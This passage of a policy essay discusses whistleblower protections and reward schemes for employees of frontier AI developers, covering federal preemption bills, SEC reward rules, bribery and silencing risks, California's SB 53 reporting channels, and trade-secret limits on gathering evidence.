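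Another federal bill could change the state protections. A House draft released in June 2026 combined new whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the draft, said it would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the resulting FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

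Even a broad law is hard to use if the employer gives another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this discourages other staff from speaking up.

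### How reporting systems can fail

Rewards can attract bad tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. It can permanently ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five that year. Large rewards do not necessarily lead to many baseless cases, however. Dyck and colleagues found that a smaller share of fraud suits were frivolous in healthcare, where whistleblowers can earn large rewards, than elsewhere. The best-tested safeguard is to pay only after investigators confirm a report, as the SEC's program and the False Claims Act have done for years.

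An opportunist could also let real bribery continue in the hope of a bigger reward, or take part in it and then claim a reward. In 2025, the SEC reduced eight whistleblower awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An AI reward scheme would also need a rule against employees inviting a bribe in order to report it. A fixed reward would help, because employees couldn't increase it by negotiating a larger bribe. Paying a small part of the reward soon after a credible report could make a long investigation easier for whistleblowers to endure. No AI company is known to have tried either idea.

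Someone could also pay the witness to stay silent. In the invented example, the colleague expects to gain only $200,000 by reporting, so the bribed engineer could buy their silence for little more than that. A company that has bribed an auditor could offer the witness a settlement or a promotion. SB 53 and the SEC's rules restrict contracts that block reports to the authorities, like those OpenAI once asked departing staff to sign, but these rules can't stop a witness from accepting a better job and staying silent. Larger rewards for reporting raise the price of silence, as does having more people who could report. Sparing the first participant who confesses would also help, but of these measures, only the restrictions on contracts are in regular use.

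Internal channels can fail because the people accused may control them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Under the bill, an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report, but the staff who handle it may still work for that person. Luskin welcomes the secure channel in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), despite her wider criticism of the law.

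A channel that leads to independent directors or an outside body is safer. US law requires the audit committees of listed companies to set up confidential, anonymous channels for complaints about accounting, and this requirement now applies to Anthropic. The evidence that this helps is weak, since Dyck and colleagues found no effect from Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provisions. Staff at a regulator also need an outside channel, because the official who receives an internal complaint may be the one taking bribes.

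Finally, an insider could copy secrets and claim to be gathering evidence. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, but not people who send the same files to a newspaper or a rival. A careful scheme would ask insiders to say where the evidence is rather than copy it, so that vetted investigators could collect it. A guilty executive might delete the files first, so investigators would need the power to order the company to preserve them within hours. The 2016 rule is not known to have been tested at a frontier AI developer, and such a collection service would be new.
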